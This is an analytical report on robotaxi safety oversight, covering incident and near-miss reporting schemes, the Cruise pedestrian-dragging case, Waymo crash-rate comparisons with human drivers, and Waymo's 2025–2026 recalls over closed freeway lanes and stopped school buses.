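Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027. The Act allows the government to require safety information from companies but leaves the list of reportable events to later regulations, so how useful the scheme is for near-miss reporting depends on those regulations. Until the full system is in force, trials rely mainly on a voluntary code of practice, which asks companies to record data and cooperate with investigators.

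Two parts of the Act address problems that the American schemes have had. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm rather than assign blame. It also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and senior managers can be personally liable.

Under the UN framework described earlier, manufacturers report a serious event to the authority that approved the vehicle soon after they learn of the event. They also send periodic summaries of other events. Regulators could therefore receive both individual cases and trends, but each country will have to put the system into practice. NHTSA asked for public comment on the parallel text partly to consider how it might relate to future American rules.

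The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The usual deadline is 15 days after the company learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Near misses do not count because the definition requires actual harm.

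Like the Act's logging duties, this reporting duty does not apply directly to cars but could cover some robots once the rules for regulated products take effect. Even then, if a home robot dropped a heavy pan beside a toddler without touching the child, the manufacturer would not have to report it.

### How aviation gets people to report near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

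The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 it gave the job to NASA. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what happened. To qualify for protection, they must do so within ten days.
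2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the name and return the identifying strip, which serves as proof that the person reported.
3. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it but does not impose a fine or suspend the licence. This applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the reporter has not committed another violation in the past five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes.
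4. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to those who can fix them, publishes a monthly bulletin and puts anonymised reports in a public database.

The immunity gives people a selfish reason to report. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude does not know whether a controller noticed, and filing a report takes little effort and protects the pilot if one did. A mandatory scheme discourages reporting if the only witness to a near miss is the person who would be punished for it.

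Pilots can believe the promise of confidentiality because their reports go to a neutral receiver. NASA cannot fine an airline or suspend a pilot, and it no longer has the reporter's name once it has returned the identification strip. Feedback gives pilots a reason to keep reporting, because they can see their reports lead to warnings or a corrected chart and can learn from other people's mistakes.

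*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including nuclear power, healthcare, rail and dams. Wei and Heim found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer information that could get them fined, so they suggest a separate system for each purpose. They also note that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, which is another argument for having a neutral body receive them. Wei and Heim call the NASA scheme the gold standard for voluntary reporting run by a non-regulator.

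In aviation, the FAA also collects reports through at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as flight attendants, technicians and airport staff. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, the FAA's systems capture about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff provided 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

The review selected industries that already had strong reporting systems, so it cannot show how often such systems fail or how much safety they add. Aviation's method would also need some changes for robotaxis, because a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to report a near miss as a pilot can. Remote staff, safety drivers and engineers could report confidentially, and they may know about problems that their managers would rather not disclose. They would mainly need protection from their employer, which the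 FAA's waiver does not provide.

The schemes compare as follows:

| | US federal order | California | EU AI Act | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Named companies | Permit holders | Providers of high-risk AI | Individual aviation workers |
| Trigger | Crash | Crash, immobilisation or system failure | Serious harm | Anything the reporter considers unsafe |
| Near misses | No | Hard braking, for test fleets | No | Yes |
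| Exposure | No | Miles | No | No |
| Who sees reports | NHTSA, and the public after redactions | DMV | National authorities | NASA, and the public without names |
| What the receiver can do | Investigate and seek a recall | Restrict or suspend the fleet | Investigate and order corrections | Warn others |

Only California collects exposure data, and only the aviation scheme covers near misses in general, so no scheme in the table would provide a near-miss rate for a commercial robotaxi fleet.

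### Why companies keep safety data to themselves

Companies could share near misses voluntarily, as United could have done in 1974, but they rarely do. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve self-driving company employees who worked with crash and near-crash data. They regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage that belonged to their companies. Preparing the data was also expensive, and sharing it could be politically difficult even between teams in the same company.

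Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but the incentive to withhold data is easy to understand. Suppose a company spends months finding and labelling a thousand cases in which its cars nearly hit cyclists. If it shared the dataset, a competitor could make its own cars safer using work the first company paid for, and a lawyer could use the cases against the first company in court. Anonymising the reports would help with the legal risk, but competitors would still benefit from the work. A regulator could reduce both problems by requiring every company to contribute, or by asking for a description of each hazard instead of the full sensor data.

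In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew one possible alternative, its proposed voluntary programme for the safety, transparency and evaluation of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Public incident databases, the best known of which is the AI Incident Database, try to fill the gap with news stories and volunteer submissions. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step, but found that they often lack the details needed to learn from an incident and have little industry support. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society.

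These databases are also a poor way to notice that a fleet has entered a more dangerous stage. If a company removes its safety drivers and published incidents double over the next three months, the cars may have become more dangerous, but the fleet may have doubled its mileage, or local journalists may have become more interested. A reader cannot distinguish these explanations without the mileage and the date of the change, though a database can still reveal a new type of failure.

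Reports from the public have similar gaps. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority used emergency calls to document robotaxis that had stopped and blocked streets. It believed the calls covered only a fraction of these stops, because most of the reported ones happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

### The Cruise case

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, received permission in August 2023 to run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at junctions, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could formally only suspend or revoke the permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

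On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. Pulling over is often a sensible response to a minor collision, but here it caused further serious injuries.

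More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging in those meetings. They intended officials to see it in the video, but the internet connection was poor in some of the meetings. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, as did the follow-up ten days later.

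Accounts differ on how much of the video Cruise showed the DMV. The California State Assembly paper refers to claims that Cruise paused it before the dragging, but Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel found no intention to deceive and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

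Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to fix their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. Cruise never regained its driverless permit in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

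The penalties for the incomplete reports were small for a company of Cruise's size. The payment to NHTSA was about 1% of the current maximum of $139 million for a related series of violations. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more, but it lost the permit only because a second agency knew what had happened. If both agencies had relied on the same incomplete account, the DMV might have let Cruise keep operating with the dangerous pull-over behaviour still in its software.

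The case also shows the limits of mandatory reporting. Cruise had a clear duty to report the crash and did so within a day, but its account left out the most important fact. A duty to submit the complete video and vehicle log automatically would have made that omission much harder, while better crash definitions or more kinds of report would not have prevented it. When some commenters asked NHTSA for independent verification in 2026, the agency replied that verification would delay reports and add to the burden. The objection about delay does not apply to raw recordings, because a company could send them without waiting for anyone to verify them.

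### Whether near-miss reporting should be mandatory

One objection to requiring near-miss reports is cost. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes a company two hours and that all the reports cost about $2.4 million a year in labour, or around $22,000 per company. NHTSA expects about 5,425 first reports of self-driving crashes a year, which may be too high, because the California State Assembly paper counted 927 in the latest 12 months.

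If self-driving vehicles had 3.5 to 11 near misses per crash, the range found for human drivers, companies would have to file 19,000 to 60,000 near-miss reports a year. At two hours each, this would cost the industry $5 million to $15 million. Reading 60,000 reports at 15 minutes each would take NHTSA's analysts at least 15,000 hours, the work of seven or eight full-time staff. The ratio for machines could be much higher, but companies could generate most of the reports automatically from their logs. The expense and staff time are therefore a good reason not to require a long written report for every near miss, but they do little to justify collecting no near-miss data.

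A more serious objection is that mandatory reporting can make the information worse. A company that expects a fine or a lawsuit for every near miss will interpret the term narrowly, search its logs less thoroughly and let its lawyers write the descriptions. A precise threshold leaves less room for interpretation, but companies can design their vehicles to avoid crossing it, for example by making cars brake just gently enough to stay below a hard-braking limit. The regulator would see fewer events and might wrongly conclude the fleet had improved.

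Voluntary reports are a worse basis for release decisions, because the companies with the most to hide can choose not to report. Ford's late discovery of two fatal crashes and the DMV's reliance on social media show that regulators can miss important events even when some reporting is compulsory. The public also seems to expect more, since 89% of Americans in a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey wanted companies to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

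Mandatory and confidential reporting work best for different information. Regulators need mandatory reports of facts that a computer can count the same way for every fleet, such as miles, hard braking, immobilisations and entries into closed roads, broken down by software version. They also need the original recordings of serious crashes. Employees are more likely to give an honest judgement of why something nearly went wrong if they can report it confidentially to an organisation that cannot punish them.

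Immunity would have to be limited. A company that reports a near miss could avoid a fine for that event, but it should still have to fix the defect. Otherwise, it could report that its cars fail to detect cyclists, then keep expanding the fleet.

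## Crash rates of robotaxi fleets

The federal crash reports leave out mileage, but Waymo publishes its own, so researchers can calculate its crash rate per mile. According to Waymo, over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Independent researchers have also found a large reduction. These results are good evidence about the service so far, but much less useful for deciding whether to release new software or enter a new city.

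### How a crash-rate study works

A retrospective crash-rate study covers driving that has already happened. It has five steps:

1. Choose a severity threshold, such as any crash with a reported injury.
2. Count the fleet's crashes above that threshold, regardless of fault.
3. Divide by the fleet's driverless miles.
4. Calculate the same rate for human drivers on similar roads, from police reports and official traffic estimates.
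5. Compare the two rates.

Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers had 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower.

The threshold matters because robotaxi companies report very minor collisions. In 41% of the vehicle-to-vehicle and object collisions that Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA estimates that human drivers don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Comparing every robotaxi collision with only police-reported human crashes would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

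Towing is also a poor threshold. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counts 791 crashes in which only the self-driving vehicle needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage alone would not explain this difference, because self-driving cars are usually the ones that get hit, often while stationary. Companies tow even barely damaged cars if they cannot resume driving by themselves.

Researchers can also make the mistake of comparing a rate of crashed vehicles with a rate of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the human rate has to count crashed vehicles too. The US had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Using the lower figure would make robotaxis look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to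 human drivers, as using the higher one. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* cites several studies that made this kind of mistake. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work for Waymo, but their arithmetic is correct.

Waymo's method comes from peer-reviewed studies by its own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) found an injury-crash rate 80% below the human rate over 7.14 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (95% interval 87% to 99%) and no crash type significantly more common than among human drivers.

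### How the comparison changes the answer

The most important independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and removed about a quarter, mostly because the event was not a crash, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving. For the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

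That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% (95% interval 60% to 75%) below that of human drivers in the same urban areas.

San Francisco shows why this differs from Waymo's own result. The table uses the human rates from both sources:

| Crashes counted | Human drivers used for comparison | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
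| Any reported injury | Streets where Waymo drives, corrected for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Any reported injury | Streets where Waymo drives, uncorrected | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% |
| Any reported injury | Whole urban area, uncorrected | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% |
| Injury crashes worth reporting to police | Whole urban area, uncorrected | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| All crashes worth reporting to police | Whole urban area, uncorrected | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |

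The correction assumes that police hear about only 68% of human injury crashes, so it divides 4.56 by 0.68 to get 6.71. The 68% figure is a national estimate and could be wrong for San Francisco. Across all of Waymo's cities, removing the correction lowers the reduction from 82% to about 74%.

The choice of roads makes a larger difference. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and crowded central streets have more crashes per mile. The urban area that Teoh and colleagues used also includes Oakland and other surrounding places. But location may not explain the whole gap between 4.56 and 1.27. The sources cover different years, and the official mileage for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

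The 47% figure is the least fair of the five because it includes minor injuries in Waymo's crashes that the police would never have recorded for a human driver, and it compares city streets with suburbs. The 76% figure corrects the first problem but relies on only five Waymo crashes. Waymo's cars did better than human drivers in every comparison, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

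### The latest figures

Waymo shows its latest intervals only in charts, but the crash counts give approximate ones:

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

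The intervals allow for luck in the number of Waymo crashes, but not for mistakes in the human rates.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end collisions, the numbers were 169 and 88, so this type makes up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of the rear-end collisions that Teoh and colleagues studied, the other driver hit the Waymo car.

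Some of the reduction in injuries comes from robotaxis driving without passengers, when there is nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds that someone was injured in 66% of reasonably serious crashes involving human drivers, 28% of those involving driverless cars and 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injured someone. They do not explain the 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, since airbags open whether or not the car is occupied.

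Jang summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent car models, which have better safety equipment.

### Deaths are still too rare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. On the roads Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles.

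If the vehicles had been in only one such crash, that would be fairly strong evidence of a crash rate below the human one, because a fleet with the human rate would have a 2% chance of one or none. Two crashes would not meet the usual 95% standard, because the same fleet would have a 6% chance of two or fewer. A single crash could therefore change the conclusion. Waymo has now driven more than the 275 million miles discussed earlier, but that figure applies only to a fleet that has caused no deaths.

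Serious-injury counts for individual cities can also be too small to show much. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, where its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. Waymo's cars also had none in Los Angeles, which is much stronger evidence because human drivers would have had about ten there.

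### Why other companies are hard to compare

Scanlon and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, only one company had released enough data for a rigorous comparison. Teoh and colleagues found 53 reported crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, from 2021 to 2024, of which 10 were possibly worth reporting to the police. If Zoox drove 2 million miles in that time, it had 5 of these crashes per million miles, which is worse than the human average of about 4. If it drove 10 million, its rate was 1 per million, slightly better than Waymo's. Almost all of the cars had a safety driver, so even a rate based on the correct mileage would be weak evidence about Zoox's driverless service.

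Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. Outsiders cannot calculate the service's crash rate without its mileage. The Tesla crashes described earlier involved driver-assistance systems, so they do not indicate how often its robotaxis crash.

Redactions also make crash reports harder to interpret. Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had some text redacted, and a few were redacted entirely. Without a description, a researcher may be unable to tell a scraped bumper from a serious collision. Even complete descriptions can omit important details. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that the company's description did not mention the airbag in at least 18% of the crashes where one opened.

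The federal order covers only American roads, and none of these studies includes Apollo Go's service in China. A fair comparison of that service with human drivers would need its crash counts and mileage, along with human crash rates from the same cities.

Other robotaxi companies may not be as safe as Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) finds that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's.

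Researchers can still compare the mix of crashes without knowing the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Such comparisons can help identify what a system does well or badly, but they cannot show whether it is safe, because a software update that doubled the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

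### Results arrive after the decision

Waymo published its figures for March 2026 in late June. The IIHS study, published in July 2026, covered four years of driving through December 2024. Waymo's cars drove roughly as far between April and June 2026 as they had in those four years, so most of their driving came after the study period.

Waymo also combines crash data from every software version it has used in driverless service. Splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes for a firm comparison, especially of serious injuries. The company says it uses other methods to decide whether a version is ready for release, then uses crash rates to check that process. This is sensible, but a good crash rate mostly supports release decisions Waymo has already made, and supports the next one only if the new software and places resemble the old ones.

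Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who argues for rapid robotaxi expansion because doctors end a drug trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. It also quotes an author who argues the opposite, that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. The second argument leaves out the comparison group, since patients also die in trials of drugs that work. A weakness of the first is that a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas a robotaxi company keeps changing its software and the conditions in which its cars drive.

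### Why crashes can rise while the rate falls

In the IIHS data, Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes worth reporting to police in 2023 and 47 in 2024. Over the same period, their mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million:

2023: 16 / 9.12 = 1.75 crashes per million miles

2024: 47 / 39.99 = 1.18 crashes per million miles

Crashes nearly tripled, but mileage more than quadrupled, so the crash rate fell by a third. It fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, which suggests that the improvement did not come only from driving more in safer cities. With so few crashes, though, a change of this size could be due to chance.

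The crash rate per mile is the better measure of how well the cars drive, but a city has to deal with the total number of crashes. Expanding a fleet reduces that total only if it replaces enough human driving. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Those 5.6 miles include empty trips between passengers.

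### How an average hides a new hazard

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 67 injury crashes, the same rate as Waymo's. A software update then introduces a fault that appears only in night-time roadworks, where the cars drive 0.2% of their miles. The injury-crash rate there rises thirtyfold, to 20 per million miles:

| | Million miles | Injury crashes before | Injury crashes after |
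|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time roadworks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Everywhere else | 99.8 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 71 |

The cars are now about five times as dangerous in roadworks as an average human driver is overall, but the fleet's reduction in injury crashes falls only from 82% to 81%. Nobody would notice that change, because chance alone could easily move the yearly total from 67 to anywhere between about 51 and 83.

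An analyst who examined night-time roadworks separately would quickly see the problem, because at the old rate the chance of four or more crashes there would be about 1 in 80,000. But the analyst would have to think of checking and know how far the cars had driven in roadworks. Scanlon and colleagues recommend choosing comparisons in advance, so that nobody can search the data and publish only flattering results. That is good practice for measuring overall safety, but comparisons chosen in advance will not cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. A company therefore also needs to search its data more freely and treat what it finds as a reason to investigate.

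Waymo's published reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. This is good evidence that injury crashes overall did not become much more common during the last 100 million miles, but weak evidence that no new hazard appeared. The comparison excludes freeways, so it would have missed any injuries caused when the cars entered closed freeway lanes. On city streets, a fault that sent cars into closed lanes 400 times without hurting anyone would not change the injury rate.

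## Waymo's repeated incidents on freeways and at school buses, 2025–2026

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times between April and November 2026. Eleven of those entries came after Waymo had recalled the cars and corrected their software. In 2025 a separate fault made its cars pass stopped school buses, and they continued after another recall. Neither problem caused a reported injury, so the evidence comes from recall filings, videos and investigations of individual events rather than crash rates.

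### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The dates up to June 2026 in the table below come from the version of the recall report that Waymo submitted to NHTSA on July 2. The counts for October and November come from later recall documents, as summarised in Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

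| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway roadworks in Phoenix |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how its cars respond to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
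| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software and, from June 25, begins to resume freeway driving |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo narrows the conditions in which its cars may use freeways |
| November 9 | Three more entries |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| By November 17 | Waymo pauses driverless freeway rides in its other markets |
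| November 19 | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars without a final remedy |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars entered roadworks after missing signs for closures that road authorities had planned in advance, so better information about scheduled roadworks could help. The Bay Area cars, by contrast, were already on the freeway when they drove between the cones. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, a car might have crossed a line of cones to avoid a merging lorry. Engineers would correct the two mistakes in different parts of the software, but Waymo did not say how many cars made each one.

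Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, told CBS that the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it. Slade thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

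The June update addressed both explanations. It improved how cars recognize construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It returned to freeways gradually. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) dates the return in Phoenix to July 29, a month after the date in Waymo's filing. The earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers. Waymo then added freeway rides in Austin in September.

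If Waymo's cars entered no closed lanes in the roughly 14 weeks between June 25 and October 1, that was still weak evidence that the fix would work through the autumn. By the earlier calculation for accident-free operation, a company that was 50% sure its fix was complete could be 95% confident of about three more weeks without such an incident at the same amount of freeway driving. Adding cars or cities would shorten that period.

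### California's order and Waymo's response

Two events in early November led to California's order. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic so that workers could clear debris. According to Freedom Bunker, several officers had to block the car with their vehicles before it stayed back. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have helped on I-280, where the police were stopping traffic on an open road.

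Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) follows California's DMV in dating the Burlingame event to November 5, while the recall documents list three entries on November 9. These may be separate events or one event with two dates. The difference matters because only an event on November 9 would show that Waymo's November 6 restrictions also failed. Waymo has the cars' logs, so its date is probably right.

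The DMV concluded that driverless freeway operation posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) said this had happened after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The DMV used its new power to restrict one part of a service, so Waymo could keep operating on city streets. The order has no end date, and before it is lifted Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

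Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody was hurt, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). It extended the pause to states that had not asked for one and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. None of the eleven entries in the November recall caused a collision or injury.

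The facts are compatible with both positions. Waymo's cars may have entered only a tiny fraction of the closures they passed, but a car entering a work zone at speed could kill several people, and Waymo had already tried to correct the behaviour at least twice. The stronger argument for the order is that the behaviour recurred, because this showed that Waymo did not yet understand the problem well enough to predict when it would happen.

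The DMV's account of the three Burlingame entries was public by November 17, two days before Waymo filed the recall. The I-280 video had millions of views, so outsiders knew far more about one attempt to pass the police than about most of the closed-lane entries. As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a final remedy and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

### School buses

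Waymo traced the school-bus fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while children were getting off.

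The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour, so an update to one part of the software had made an older part dangerous. Testing either part alone could easily have missed the fault. A staged software release also failed to catch it. Waymo took until mid-September to deploy the August version widely, and the first known event came on September 22. A small group of cars with the new version might have encountered very few school buses, especially before the school year was fully under way.

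Waymo's monitoring detected that first event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued while the bus's stop arm was still extended. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. The company approved a fix outside its normal release schedule on October 30 and installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17. It recalled 3,067 cars in December, after they had all received the update.

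Outsiders were also finding that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off. In Austin, school bus cameras had recorded 19 violations by early December. The school district's lawyer wrote that one car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

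The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., just over eight hours each school day, until it had fixed the problem. On December 1, after the 20th citation, the district published its videos, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. Four days later, Waymo announced the recall and said its November updates had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

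The violations continued, and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported 23 violations in Austin by late January, when the district again asked Waymo to stop operating at these times. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, also opened an investigation.

One later case had a different mechanism. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence as preliminary. The software had stopped the car correctly, so correcting its predictions could not have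 prevented this violation. Waymo would also have to improve how it trains remote staff, what they can see, or the rules for when a car follows their answers.

Even before the recall, the release that Waymo blamed may not have been the only cause of the violations. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) lists six violations from May to November 2025. If any of them happened before the August 20 release, they must have had another cause.

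In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to investigate whether Waymo's recall remedy had worked. Most of the reported violations happened after Waymo installed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Flooded roads, police signals and a child near a school

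On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo restricted operation in places and weather where its cars were likely to encounter flooded, higher-speed roads. It later recalled 3,791 cars, and in its May filing with NHTSA it described these limits as an interim remedy while it developed a final one. The limits did not prevent every such event, and CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

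The other recall Waymo filed on November 19 concerned police hand signals. On May 8 a Waymo car recognised a police officer's signal to stop at a junction and obeyed it. When passing traffic blocked its view of the officer, the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished correcting the problem on November 6.

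In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for a street beside a school at drop-off time.

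Waymo could be right that its car braked better than a person would have, even if a careful driver would already have been going more slowly. Braking equally hard over a fixed distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed. Here, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. A car approaching at 15 mph (15² = 225) would therefore have stopped before reaching the child's position.

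### How long Waymo took to respond

Individual cases show how long a fault stayed on the road, which an average crash rate does not:

| Fault | First known event | First restriction or correction | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | Correction approved October 30 | 38 days |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | April 11, 2026 | Review began April 20, followed by restrictions | At least 9 days |
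| Flooded roads | April 20, 2026 | Restrictions April 20 | Same day |
| Police hand signals | May 8, 2026 | Updates began in mid-September | About 4 months |
| Lane closures in the Bay Area | May 18, 2026 | Restrictions May 19 | 1 day |
| Closed lanes in the autumn | October 1, 2026, or soon after | Restrictions November 6 | Up to 36 days |

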